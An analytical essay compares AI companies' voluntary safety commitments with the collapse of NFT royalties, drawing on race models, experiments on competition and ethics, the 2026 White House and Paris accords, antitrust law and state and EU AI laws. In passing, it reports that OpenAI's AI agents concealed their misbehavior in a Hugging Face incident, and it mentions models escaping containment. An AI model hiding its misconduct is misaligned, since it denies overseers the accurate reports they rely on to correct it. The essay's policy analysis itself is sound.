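Under the third measure, which is internal, Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's wait is about a sixth to a quarter of what he recommends. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

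Investors do not seem to have expected the announcement to hurt the business much. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it (Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). They had fallen below their initial offering price the week before, so part of the rise may have been a recovery.

### How much time the measures buy

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The figure is so low because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the big run can use the results when it starts.

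The estimate covers only when AI capabilities arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model weights harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even though powerful AI arrives almost as soon as it would have otherwise. The delay could also have a larger downside than the estimate suggests, because customers may have to wait the full six weeks for the next model.

The 14-day wait would cause a longer total delay if it lasted, because it applies again to each new model. Lifland puts the median delay at about two weeks for full automation of AI research and about four weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model and find that a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström's rough calculation gives 84 days, based on six generations of models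 with a 14-day wait each. He assumes that all progress stops during each wait, which he considers generous. Gould and Bostock assume that researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

All these figures assume that Anthropic's experiment becomes a lasting rule. They also depend on a model of how quickly AI will speed up its own development, and forecasters disagree widely about this. Even so, the estimates suggest that the measures Anthropic has adopted on its own are modest, which may be why it was able to act without other companies.

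### Doubts among the staff

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think the problems can be fixed, while others say the companies should stop training new models. Researchers and other employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

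OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

Anthropic's second point affects how much credit a withheld release deserves. A company that keeps its best model private loses sales, but it can still use the model to build the next one. If internal models are speeding up research as much as the companies believe, that use could be worth more to them than a few months of revenue. The 14-day wait is the only measure in the table aimed specifically at it.

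The employees' fears don't prove what executives will do, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, but employees know more than outsiders about how their companies make these decisions. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it does not.

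### Telling restraint from delay

Magic Eden and OpenSea both defended royalties in public, at some cost, but Magic Eden gave them up about five weeks later and OpenSea about 14 weeks later. By 5 December 2026, the calls for an AI slowdown were about 12 weeks old and Anthropic's November announcement was less than a week old. OpenSea was still collecting royalties in full 12 weeks after it defended them.

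The marketplaces dropped royalties after losing trade to competitors that had already done so. Anthropic and OpenAI have not clearly faced equivalent pressure, because each slowed down in a year when the other was also having safety problems. The most informative case would be a company that has had no recent accident to explain its caution, yet keeps holding back after a less careful rival has released a better model and begun to take its customers.

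Anthropic's pretraining delay could provide such a test. If a rival pulled ahead in December and Anthropic's security still fell short of the new standard in January, lasting restraint would mean postponing the run again. Starting on schedule with a weaker standard would resemble OpenSea's retreat. Outsiders could tell the difference only if Anthropic published the standard or let its outside evaluators report on it.

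OpenAI's monitoring is worth watching because cutting it would save money immediately and customers would not notice. OpenAI also wrote in its September post on safety cases that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Stopping a run because the documentation was inadequate, before anything had gone wrong, would be stronger evidence than another pause after an incident.

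## How far the royalty case applies to AI

Royalties were unusually easy to undercut. A trader could switch marketplaces in minutes, a small team could open a new one, and the creators who lost the money had little power over the companies that stopped collecting it. AI companies differ from the marketplaces on most of these points, but not all of the differences make their promises more likely to be kept.

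| Feature | NFT royalties | AI safety commitments | Which looks sturdier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of switching | Close to zero | Low for many tasks, but months of work for a model built into products | AI, slightly |
| Visibility of a breach | Public | Often hidden | Royalties |
| Who bears the harm | Creators | Mostly outsiders, partly the developer | AI |
| Firms that matter | One or two on each blockchain | About four at the frontier, more just behind it | Neither, clearly |
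| Entry | Cheap | Very expensive at the frontier, cheaper behind it | AI, at the frontier |
| Firm's own gain from the norm | Small | Fewer accidents and a more reliable product | AI |

### How easily customers leave

Business customers change AI suppliers to save money. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China reported on a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Cursor's Composer 2 was reportedly built on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that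 startups and Fortune 500 companies choose such models because they are cheap, easy to customize and work well. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert quoted in the article, expects companies to "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost".

NFT traders behaved much like this, but the evidence that safety commitments drive AI customers away is weaker than it looks. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) gives capability, cost and customization as reasons for choosing Chinese models. None of these suggests that customers left because American developers were too careful. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes the low prices to state investment, subsidized computing power and developers willing to run heavy losses, and accuses major Chinese developers of copying the abilities of American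 models. An American company could therefore drop all its safety promises and still be more expensive. OpenSea, by contrast, could match Blur's charges overnight by making royalties optional and suspending its own fee.

Switching AI models also takes more effort than switching NFT marketplaces. NFT owners could list on several sites at once, but the committee says a company that has adapted a model and built it into its products may need months of work to replace it. The committee wants companies to avoid Chinese models, so it has a reason to stress this difficulty, but some of this work is hard to avoid.

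### How many firms matter, and who can enter

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin counts four top American AI companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. That is few enough for cooperation, because four equal firms in the repeated game used earlier for the marketplaces need a discount factor of only 0.75 to sustain it. But there were also few marketplaces, and newcomers with no profits to protect undid their arrangement.

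Nobody can enter the AI frontier as cheaply as X2Y2 entered the NFT market. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure and equipment could reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027. A company that has raised enough money to compete at the frontier has a lot to lose.

It is much easier to enter the market a few months behind the frontier than at it. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. The House Homeland Security Committee says the model did this about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. Anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

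A promise to withhold a dangerous ability may therefore protect the public for only a few months, even if the company keeps its promise. Defenders can still use those months to repair software. Promises about containing a company's own models are harder to undercut, because Zhipu's release does not make an OpenAI model more likely to break out of a test.

### Who is hurt, and who can tell

When marketplaces stopped collecting royalties, creators bore most of the loss. AI accidents and misuse also hurt people other than the developer. In the autumn of 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But an accident can hurt the developer too. The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to halt some of its training.

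How much self-interest protects the public depends on the developer's share of the damage. Suppose an accident would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion, and a safeguard makes it one percentage point less likely. The safeguard is worth $100 million to the developer and $1 billion to society as a whole. A developer that considers only its own losses will buy the safeguard if it costs $50 million but not if it costs $300 million. Self-interest should therefore keep some safeguards in place even without a promise, though fewer than the public would want.

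Martin writes that the companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody wants to slow down without assurance that the others will not take advantage. That description fits them better than it fit the marketplaces. Marketplaces may be no worse off if they all drop royalties, but AI companies all face more accidents if they all drop their safeguards. The AI companies therefore have their own reason to want a common rule, which helps explain why several chief executives have asked for one. But investors give them a reason not to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week of the September calls for a slowdown.

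AI safety commitments compare worst with NFT royalties in how easily outsiders can spot a breach. Anyone could look up a missing royalty on the blockchain, but outsiders usually cannot tell whether an AI company has run a test properly. The company may not know either. In the Hugging Face case, Martin writes, OpenAI's AI agents concealed their misbehavior. Royalties collapsed even though everybody could see who was paying, so public records alone would not make AI companies keep their commitments. A company that secretly skips a test has one less incentive than the marketplaces had, because it cannot advertise the fact to customers as they advertised low charges. Skipping the test still saves time, though, and rivals who suspect it may do the same.

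The royalty comparison fits best where a safeguard protects third parties but inconveniences customers, such as a model's refusal to answer questions about hacking. A security researcher with a legitimate purpose may switch to a model that answers. The comparison fits the containment of unreleased models much less well, because customers never see that safeguard and it also protects the company.

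### A race in which caution costs speed

Even a developer that would suffer from its own accident may take large risks to win a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a model of several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level s between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for complete safety. Its score is

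c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions make no difference, because they do not finish.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to it, where e is enmity. At e = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it does not mind who wins. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score and skill can add up to μ, so a higher μ means skill counts for more compared with risk-taking.

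Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must lower its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning in this way is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps the second team from trying to win. That level is Δ/e, where Δ is the lead, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. With e = 1, the leader accepts a 60% chance of disaster when its lead is 0.4 and a 10% chance when its lead is 0.9. By this reasoning, a field in which companies are only a few months apart is dangerous.

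If teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, they all choose s = μ/(en), capped at 1, which is complete safety. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), with the same cap, so weaker teams take more risk. The table shows the overall chance of disaster when μ is 2.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
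| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in all three cases. Information about a team's own strength or its rivals' also raises the risk, most clearly when there are only two teams. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. Reducing the enmity between teams lowers the risk considerably.

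There are exceptions. If teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, more teams can make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that skimped on safety. With μ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. When skill matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capabilities than if they know only their own.

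Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with one winner, while real companies release one AI model after another and lose customers if a model is unreliable, so the percentages are not forecasts. Their model still counts against the hopeful argument that developers will be careful because a disaster would hurt them as well. In it, a disaster is the worst result for everyone, yet the leader still takes a 60% risk when its lead is small.

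The model is also a reason to doubt the value of some kinds of openness. Leading companies publish test results and can try each other's released AI systems, so they are closest to the bottom row of the table. But information about safeguards differs from information about capabilities because it can show whether a rival is keeping an agreement. The teams in the model cannot make agreements, so they have no use for that evidence.

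### Promises backed by penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two developers compete for a large prize and can make agreements. A safe developer works at speed 1, and an unsafe one at a higher speed, s. An unsafe developer loses everything if there is a disaster, which happens with probability p.

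Take a speed of 1.5, a 50% chance of disaster and a prize worth 100 for each round of work at normal speed. Leaving out the small running costs and income in the model, the developer in each row earns the following per round:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 75 | 37.5 |

An unsafe developer racing a safe one always finishes first. Its speed raises the prize to 150 per round, but the risk of disaster halves the expected prize to 75. The race is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, yet two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones.

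The dilemma arises only when the risk p is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), or between 33% and 78% at this speed. Below that range, unsafe work prevails and also earns the two developers more in total than safe work. Above it, safe work prevails without any rules.

Han and colleagues describe punishing unsafe work in the low-risk range as over-regulation. But in their model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. Under the model, a 30% chance of disaster is worth taking at a speed of 1.5, which would be hard to defend if the disaster also harmed outsiders.

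They then let the developers agree in advance to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it, and a developer that declines may take risks without penalty. One that accepts and then cuts corners can be punished by having its work slowed down. There are five strategies:

- Accept the agreement, keep it, and punish a partner that cheats.
- Accept and keep it, but leave the punishing to others.
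- Accept it and cheat.
- Decline it and take risks openly.
- Decline it but work safely anyway.

Developers tend to copy whichever strategies earn more. In simulations, open risk-takers dominate when the risk is low. Punishers dominate in the lower part of the dilemma range, and developers that are safe without an agreement dominate at higher risks. Cheaters can survive if punishment is inefficient, for example if slowing a cheater slows the punisher just as much. An outside body such as the European Union or the United Nations could punish cheaters instead, with similar results.

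The punishers follow a kind of matching clause, because they work safely only with a partner that has accepted the agreement. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which committed developers work safely whatever their partner does. Safety was about the same, so the penalty seems to matter more than the matching clause.

Despite the paper's title, only joining is voluntary in its model, and a developer that joins faces a penalty if it breaks its word. AI companies' promises to the White House carried no formal penalty, and Anthropic could withdraw its promise to stop by publishing a new policy. The model is therefore no reason to expect such promises to hold when the risk is moderate and speed is valuable.

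The model also assumes that someone can detect cheating, which is often hard in AI, and it includes only two developers. In earlier work with more developers, the range in which safe work prevails by itself disappeared as their number grew.

### Whether competition erodes norms in general

The prediction that AI commitments will collapse as royalties did often rests on a belief that competition weakens good conduct. Shleifer (2004) makes a well-known version of this argument in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, using examples such as child labor, corruption and the manipulation of company earnings. When unethical conduct cuts costs, competition lowers prices and business owners' incomes, and poorer owners are less willing to pay for good conduct. Shleifer also thinks competition may help in the long run, because it makes societies wealthier and people pay more for ethical behavior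 as they get richer.

Customers can also push firms toward misconduct. The Dish's *Competition And Corruption* (2012) quotes research which found that service stations appear to cheat more on car emissions tests the greater the threat of losing customers to rivals. A driver usually wants the car to pass, much as an NFT seller wanted to avoid the royalty.

Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, argue that competition often has no effect on whether firms behave ethically. Suppose a cleaner production method costs a firm $1 more per unit, customers dislike it as much as a $2 price increase, and the owners value the good it does at $4 per unit. The firm can adopt the method, cut its price by $2, and sell as much as before. It gives up $3 per unit for something its owners value at $4, so it goes ahead regardless of how many competitors it has.

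In general, the firm chooses its level of ethical conduct, a, so that

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

The left side is the value the owners place on a little more ethical conduct, per unit sold. The right side is the extra production cost and customers' dislike of that conduct (φ′ is negative if they like it). When competition is stronger, an unpopular ethical choice loses the firm more sales, but profit margins are also lower, so each lost sale reduces its profit by less. These two effects cancel out.

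The result holds only if the owners care about the consequences in proportion to how much they sell, the cost of behaving well also grows in proportion to sales, and the firm is free to lower its price.

Royalties did not meet the condition on price. To offset a 5% royalty for the seller, OpenSea would have had to cut its fee by 5% of the sale price. Its whole fee was 2.5%, so it would have lost money on every trade. Dewatripont and Tirole predict that when customers prefer less ethical conduct and competition is intense, a highly ethical firm that cannot afford to cut its price further will imitate its less ethical rivals. OpenSea did so in February 2023.

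AI fits the other conditions badly. Much of the cost of caution is fixed for each model and doesn't depend on sales. If a delay costs $300 million, that is $3 per customer for a company with 100 million customers and $30 for one with 10 million. Competition that divides customers among more companies therefore raises each company's cost of caution per customer. The possible harm is not proportional to sales either, since a model can escape before the company has sold anything. The irrelevance result therefore offers little reassurance about AI, though it is a good reply to the claim that competition always erodes ethics.

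Hidden conduct weakens it further. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, assume that customers know only the average conduct of an industry. A firm that improves its own conduct then gets just 1/n of the customers' reward, where n is the number of firms, and the condition becomes

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)/n

In one of their examples, each firm's level of good conduct, a, satisfies a − v/n = α/(1 + a), where v is how much customers value good conduct, n is the number of firms, and α is how much the owners themselves care about it. With α and v both equal to 1, a single firm chooses a level of 1.41, and each of four firms chooses 0.80. The level stays above 0.618 however many firms there are, because the owners still care. If customers instead prefer bad conduct, secrecy makes firms behave better. The example fits business customers who would pay for safety but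 cannot tell which AI company is careful. NFT traders differed on both counts, since they disliked royalties and could see every marketplace's policy.

### What the experiments found

The evidence that markets erode morals is disputed. In a famous experiment, more people gave up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they competed in a market. Later studies with different designs cast doubt on both the finding and its interpretation.

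*Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015) describes a laboratory market where firms could make a product cheaply and harm a third person, or pay more to avoid the harm. Many buyers and sellers in Switzerland kept choosing the harmless product, even when the researchers increased competition among sellers. Participants in China traded the harmful product more often. In both countries, people showed less concern for others in the market than in a comparable decision they made individually.

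In the largest test, *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues invited research teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behavior, then ran 45 of the designs with a total of 18,123 participants. In one, people earned £0.10 for each puzzle they reported solving. Some could also win £0.70 by reporting more than another participant, which gave them an extra reason to lie. In other designs, people competed before deciding how much to give to charity.

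Competition made behavior slightly worse. The average effect was −0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.147 to −0.022) with each team's own method of analysis, and −0.086 with a common method for all the designs. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. An effect of 0.085 means that a randomly chosen person who competed would behave worse than a randomly chosen person who did not about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition made no difference.

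Results varied widely between designs. When analyzed with the teams' own methods, eight of the 45 designs gave at least suggestive evidence that competition worsened behavior, two showed that it improved behavior, and 35 showed no clear effect. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of about 0.17. If the variation follows a normal curve, competition would improve behavior in about three designs out of ten. Other teams' ratings of a design's quality did not predict the size of its measured effect.

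These experiments involved strangers competing online for small sums, so they provide little evidence about companies with billions of dollars at stake. They also count every participant equally, which leaves out the process that did most to end royalties: in a market, customers can move to the firm with the lowest standards. Royalties could have collapsed without anyone becoming less moral, because trade moved to marketplaces that did not collect them. A norm that depends on market share can therefore collapse quickly even if the average effect on individuals is small.

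### What one failed norm can establish

The royalty collapse is only one case, but it is enough to disprove the rule that a norm is safe as long as the dominant company supports it. It also shows one way such a norm can fail. Small entrants break it first, the most valuable customers follow them, and the large companies resist for a while before giving in. Anyone studying AI can look for the same sequence.

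The royalty case cannot show how often such norms fail, because people picked it for comparison after the norm had failed. Suppose 20 norms each depend on a few dominant companies. If each has an independent 10% chance of failing, there is an 88% chance that at least one will fail. If each has a 90% chance, at least one failure is practically certain. Someone looking for a failed norm would probably find one at either rate, so finding one is little evidence of which rate is right. Shleifer's examples have the same weakness, since they are all cases of conduct that people already condemned.

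The collapses of royalties on Solana and Ethereum were not independent, because the same slump hit both markets, and traders and companies on one could see what was happening on the other. Some art marketplaces kept collecting royalties throughout, so the norm did not fail everywhere even within the NFT business.

Huber and colleagues' results show how much a single example can mislead, even when researchers control the conditions. If someone ran just one of the 45 designs, chosen at random, the result could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.48 to +0.31. The royalty collapse had several simultaneous causes and no random assignment, so it is weaker evidence about competition in general than a controlled experiment would be.

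A better estimate would need a list of voluntary norms drawn up before anyone knew which would last. The study of the 2023 White House commitments comes closer because it covered every company that signed, whether or not the company had kept its commitments. Repeating the study with the same questions would show which commitments weakened as competition increased.

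## Ways to enforce AI safety commitments, compared with the royalty designs

Royalties held up best where creators restricted who could transfer the NFT instead of relying on marketplaces' goodwill. The ways to enforce AI safety commitments range similarly, from pledges that companies can break freely to controls on the chips they need.

### Joint pledges

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a document known both as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to set up four layers of checks:

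- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that tests whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that tests them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no legal duties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the government announced no way to enforce it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with harmful uses of AI. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the consumer law against deceptive claims and could act against a company that lied about its audits.

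The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed to some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

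Deadlines make the pledge easier to check, because a company either has an auditor on 1 January or does not. But the standards due in January are internal and each company hires its own auditor, so a company could comply by setting low standards and paying a lenient auditor to confirm that it meets them. Two weeks before the accord, a coalition made a similar objection to the voluntary promises of the time in a letter to Senate leaders, published by the campaign group ARI (2026). The coalition asked Congress for mandatory independent audits and safety standards set by the government.

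Of the royalty designs, the accord is most like ERC-2981, which gave creators a common way to state a royalty but left payment voluntary. The accord gives companies a common way to organize their own checks and leaves the rest to them. It has one advantage over ERC-2981, because its signers include all four companies that Martin places at the top of American AI, while even a small team could open a marketplace that ignored the royalty standard.

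Some supporters see the accord as a first step. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start". The accord's text leaves room for later "laws or regulations". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions open. The 2023 pledges, set out in the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, also came with a government promise to pursue bipartisan legislation. More than three years later, Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety.

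The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security dates from 9 November, when the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting of leaders and AI executives. The signers include six countries and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The lists of signers differ. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the company Sakana AI. *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, describes the declaration as open to new signers. The extra countries could therefore have signed later, but that would not explain why Sakana AI is missing.

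The French presidency published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). In the preamble, the signers accept that no state or company can manage all the risks alone. Developers then promise to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting models down, even during training and internal use. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". That condition lets a company refuse an evaluation without clearly breaking its word.

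A stricter clause commits the signers to "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognize. This adds little in a country without such standards, and the United States has no binding federal ones for frontier models. The declaration also includes no penalty for breaking any of its promises.

The Paris Call resembles the Creator's Alliance that Magic Eden announced in 2024, whose members backed royalties while OpenSea and Blur stayed outside. The Paris Call is weaker in one respect, because its signatories did not promise to withhold anything from a developer that ignores the declaration, whereas Magic Eden and Yuga Labs promised to support only marketplaces that honored royalties.

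### An industry body that can exclude a company

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body that would test frontier models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American brokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test models before release.

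FINRA's power comes from the Securities Exchange Act, which generally requires a broker that deals with the public to belong to a registered association. In practice, that means FINRA. A firm that leaves or is expelled loses its right to do that business, so a broker can't escape the rules by leaving. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears firms' appeals against penalties.

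An AI standards body without such a law could only take away its own approval. Whether that hurts depends on the customers. Suppose a company that leaves the body loses customers who account for a share φ of its revenue, because they buy only from members. By skipping the body's tests, it raises its revenue from everyone else by a fraction g. Leaving costs it money if

(1 − φ)(1 + g) < 1

or, put differently, if φ is greater than g/(1 + g). With g at 10%, the body needs the loyalty of customers who provide just over 9% of the company's revenue. With g at 60%, it needs 37.5%, the same share of trade that OpenSea's blocklist had to cover in the earlier example of two marketplaces. Government agencies, banks and insurers could plausibly provide the smaller share if they agreed to buy only from members. They would be much less likely to provide the larger one.

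Mark, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how a supervised body might be organized. Each member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by a government agency. Safety staff on loan from the companies would help write the audit rules. The industry would fund the body, so government pay limits wouldn't apply and it could offer market salaries. It could require tests before a model's release, such as attacks on the model by outside experts.

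The companies could end up controlling their own regulator. Mark answers that they already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal body would make this influence more public. That is a fair point about openness, but a company could use its board seat to keep a rule weak, and then cite its compliance with that rule as proof of safety.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She would add measurement standards, ways to report failed checks to the people affected, and a duty to fix the faults.

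A body with compulsory membership would resemble the allowlist in an ERC-721C token, because a newcomer would need approval before its first sale. A voluntary body would be closer to OpenSea's Operator Filter, which failed once Blur found a way around it. Even under compulsory membership, a company refused permission to sell an AI model could still use it to build the next one, whereas a marketplace gets little from an NFT it can't trade.

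### When rivals agree on limits

Antitrust law makes it risky for companies to organize a slowdown themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among the leading developers to train more slowly or release later would limit what customers can buy. Companies holding back together for safety has the same structure as companies holding back together from cutting prices, which is why a model of price collusion could describe the marketplaces that all collected royalties.

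A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because competitors cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

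Excluding a rival also carries antitrust risk. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members cut their direct telephone lines to a nonmember broker in Texas, without telling him why or giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court allowed him to sue under antitrust law. An AI standards body that persuaded cloud companies to stop serving a developer would need at least a fair procedure, and even then it might lose in court.

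Government supervision can protect an agreement among competitors from antitrust law, even when the agreement fixes prices, which is normally among the clearest violations. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court found that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. The decision also suggests that Congress, not the companies, would have to create a body that sets limits on AI training.

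Less ambitious cooperation carries less antitrust risk. Companies can share accident reports, agree on how to run a test, or ask the government to impose the same limit on everyone. Musk's suggestion that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies test each other's models before release is harder to judge. Rivals would learn about each other's abilities and launch plans, which could help them coordinate in ways that antitrust law forbids. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing rivals' capabilities also tends to make developers less careful. Independent testers could run the same tests without passing that information to competitors.

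### What state and European law requires

Three laws turn some voluntary practices into legal requirements. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act are in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | In force since January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
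| Full duties fall on | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models | Similar to California's | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, protect models from theft |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
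| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵, so its threshold covers more models. California also requires developers to send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which matters because companies now keep some of their strongest models private.

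SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published framework. But the company writes the framework and may change it, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law would punish a company that secretly skipped a promised test, but not one that removed the test from its framework first. A similar rule for royalties would have required OpenSea to collect the royalties set out in its posted policy, but would not have stopped it from changing that policy, as it did in February 2023.

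The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual turnover could gain $50 million by skipping a test and releasing a model two weeks early. Even a guaranteed fine of $1 million would not deter it. The EU's maximum fine for the same company, $1.5 billion, would deter it if the chance of paying the full amount were above 3.3%. The EU can also order a company to withdraw a model from its market.

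The EU law also has the wider reach. It applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Similarly, the artist's resale right covers professional sales of art anywhere in the Union. Both leave a gap where no professional sale takes place. The resale right does not cover private sales between collectors, and the gap in the AI law is mainly models that a company never offers in Europe and uses only for its own research.

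Congress can also override state laws. Federal copyright law overrode most of California's resale royalty. In June 2026, Reps. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### The federal bills

By December the proposals in Congress had become much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which the paper describes as a remarkable shift.

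- **FRONTIER Act.** Trahan's revised bill relies on independent organizations to check models, and sets no binding federal safety standards.
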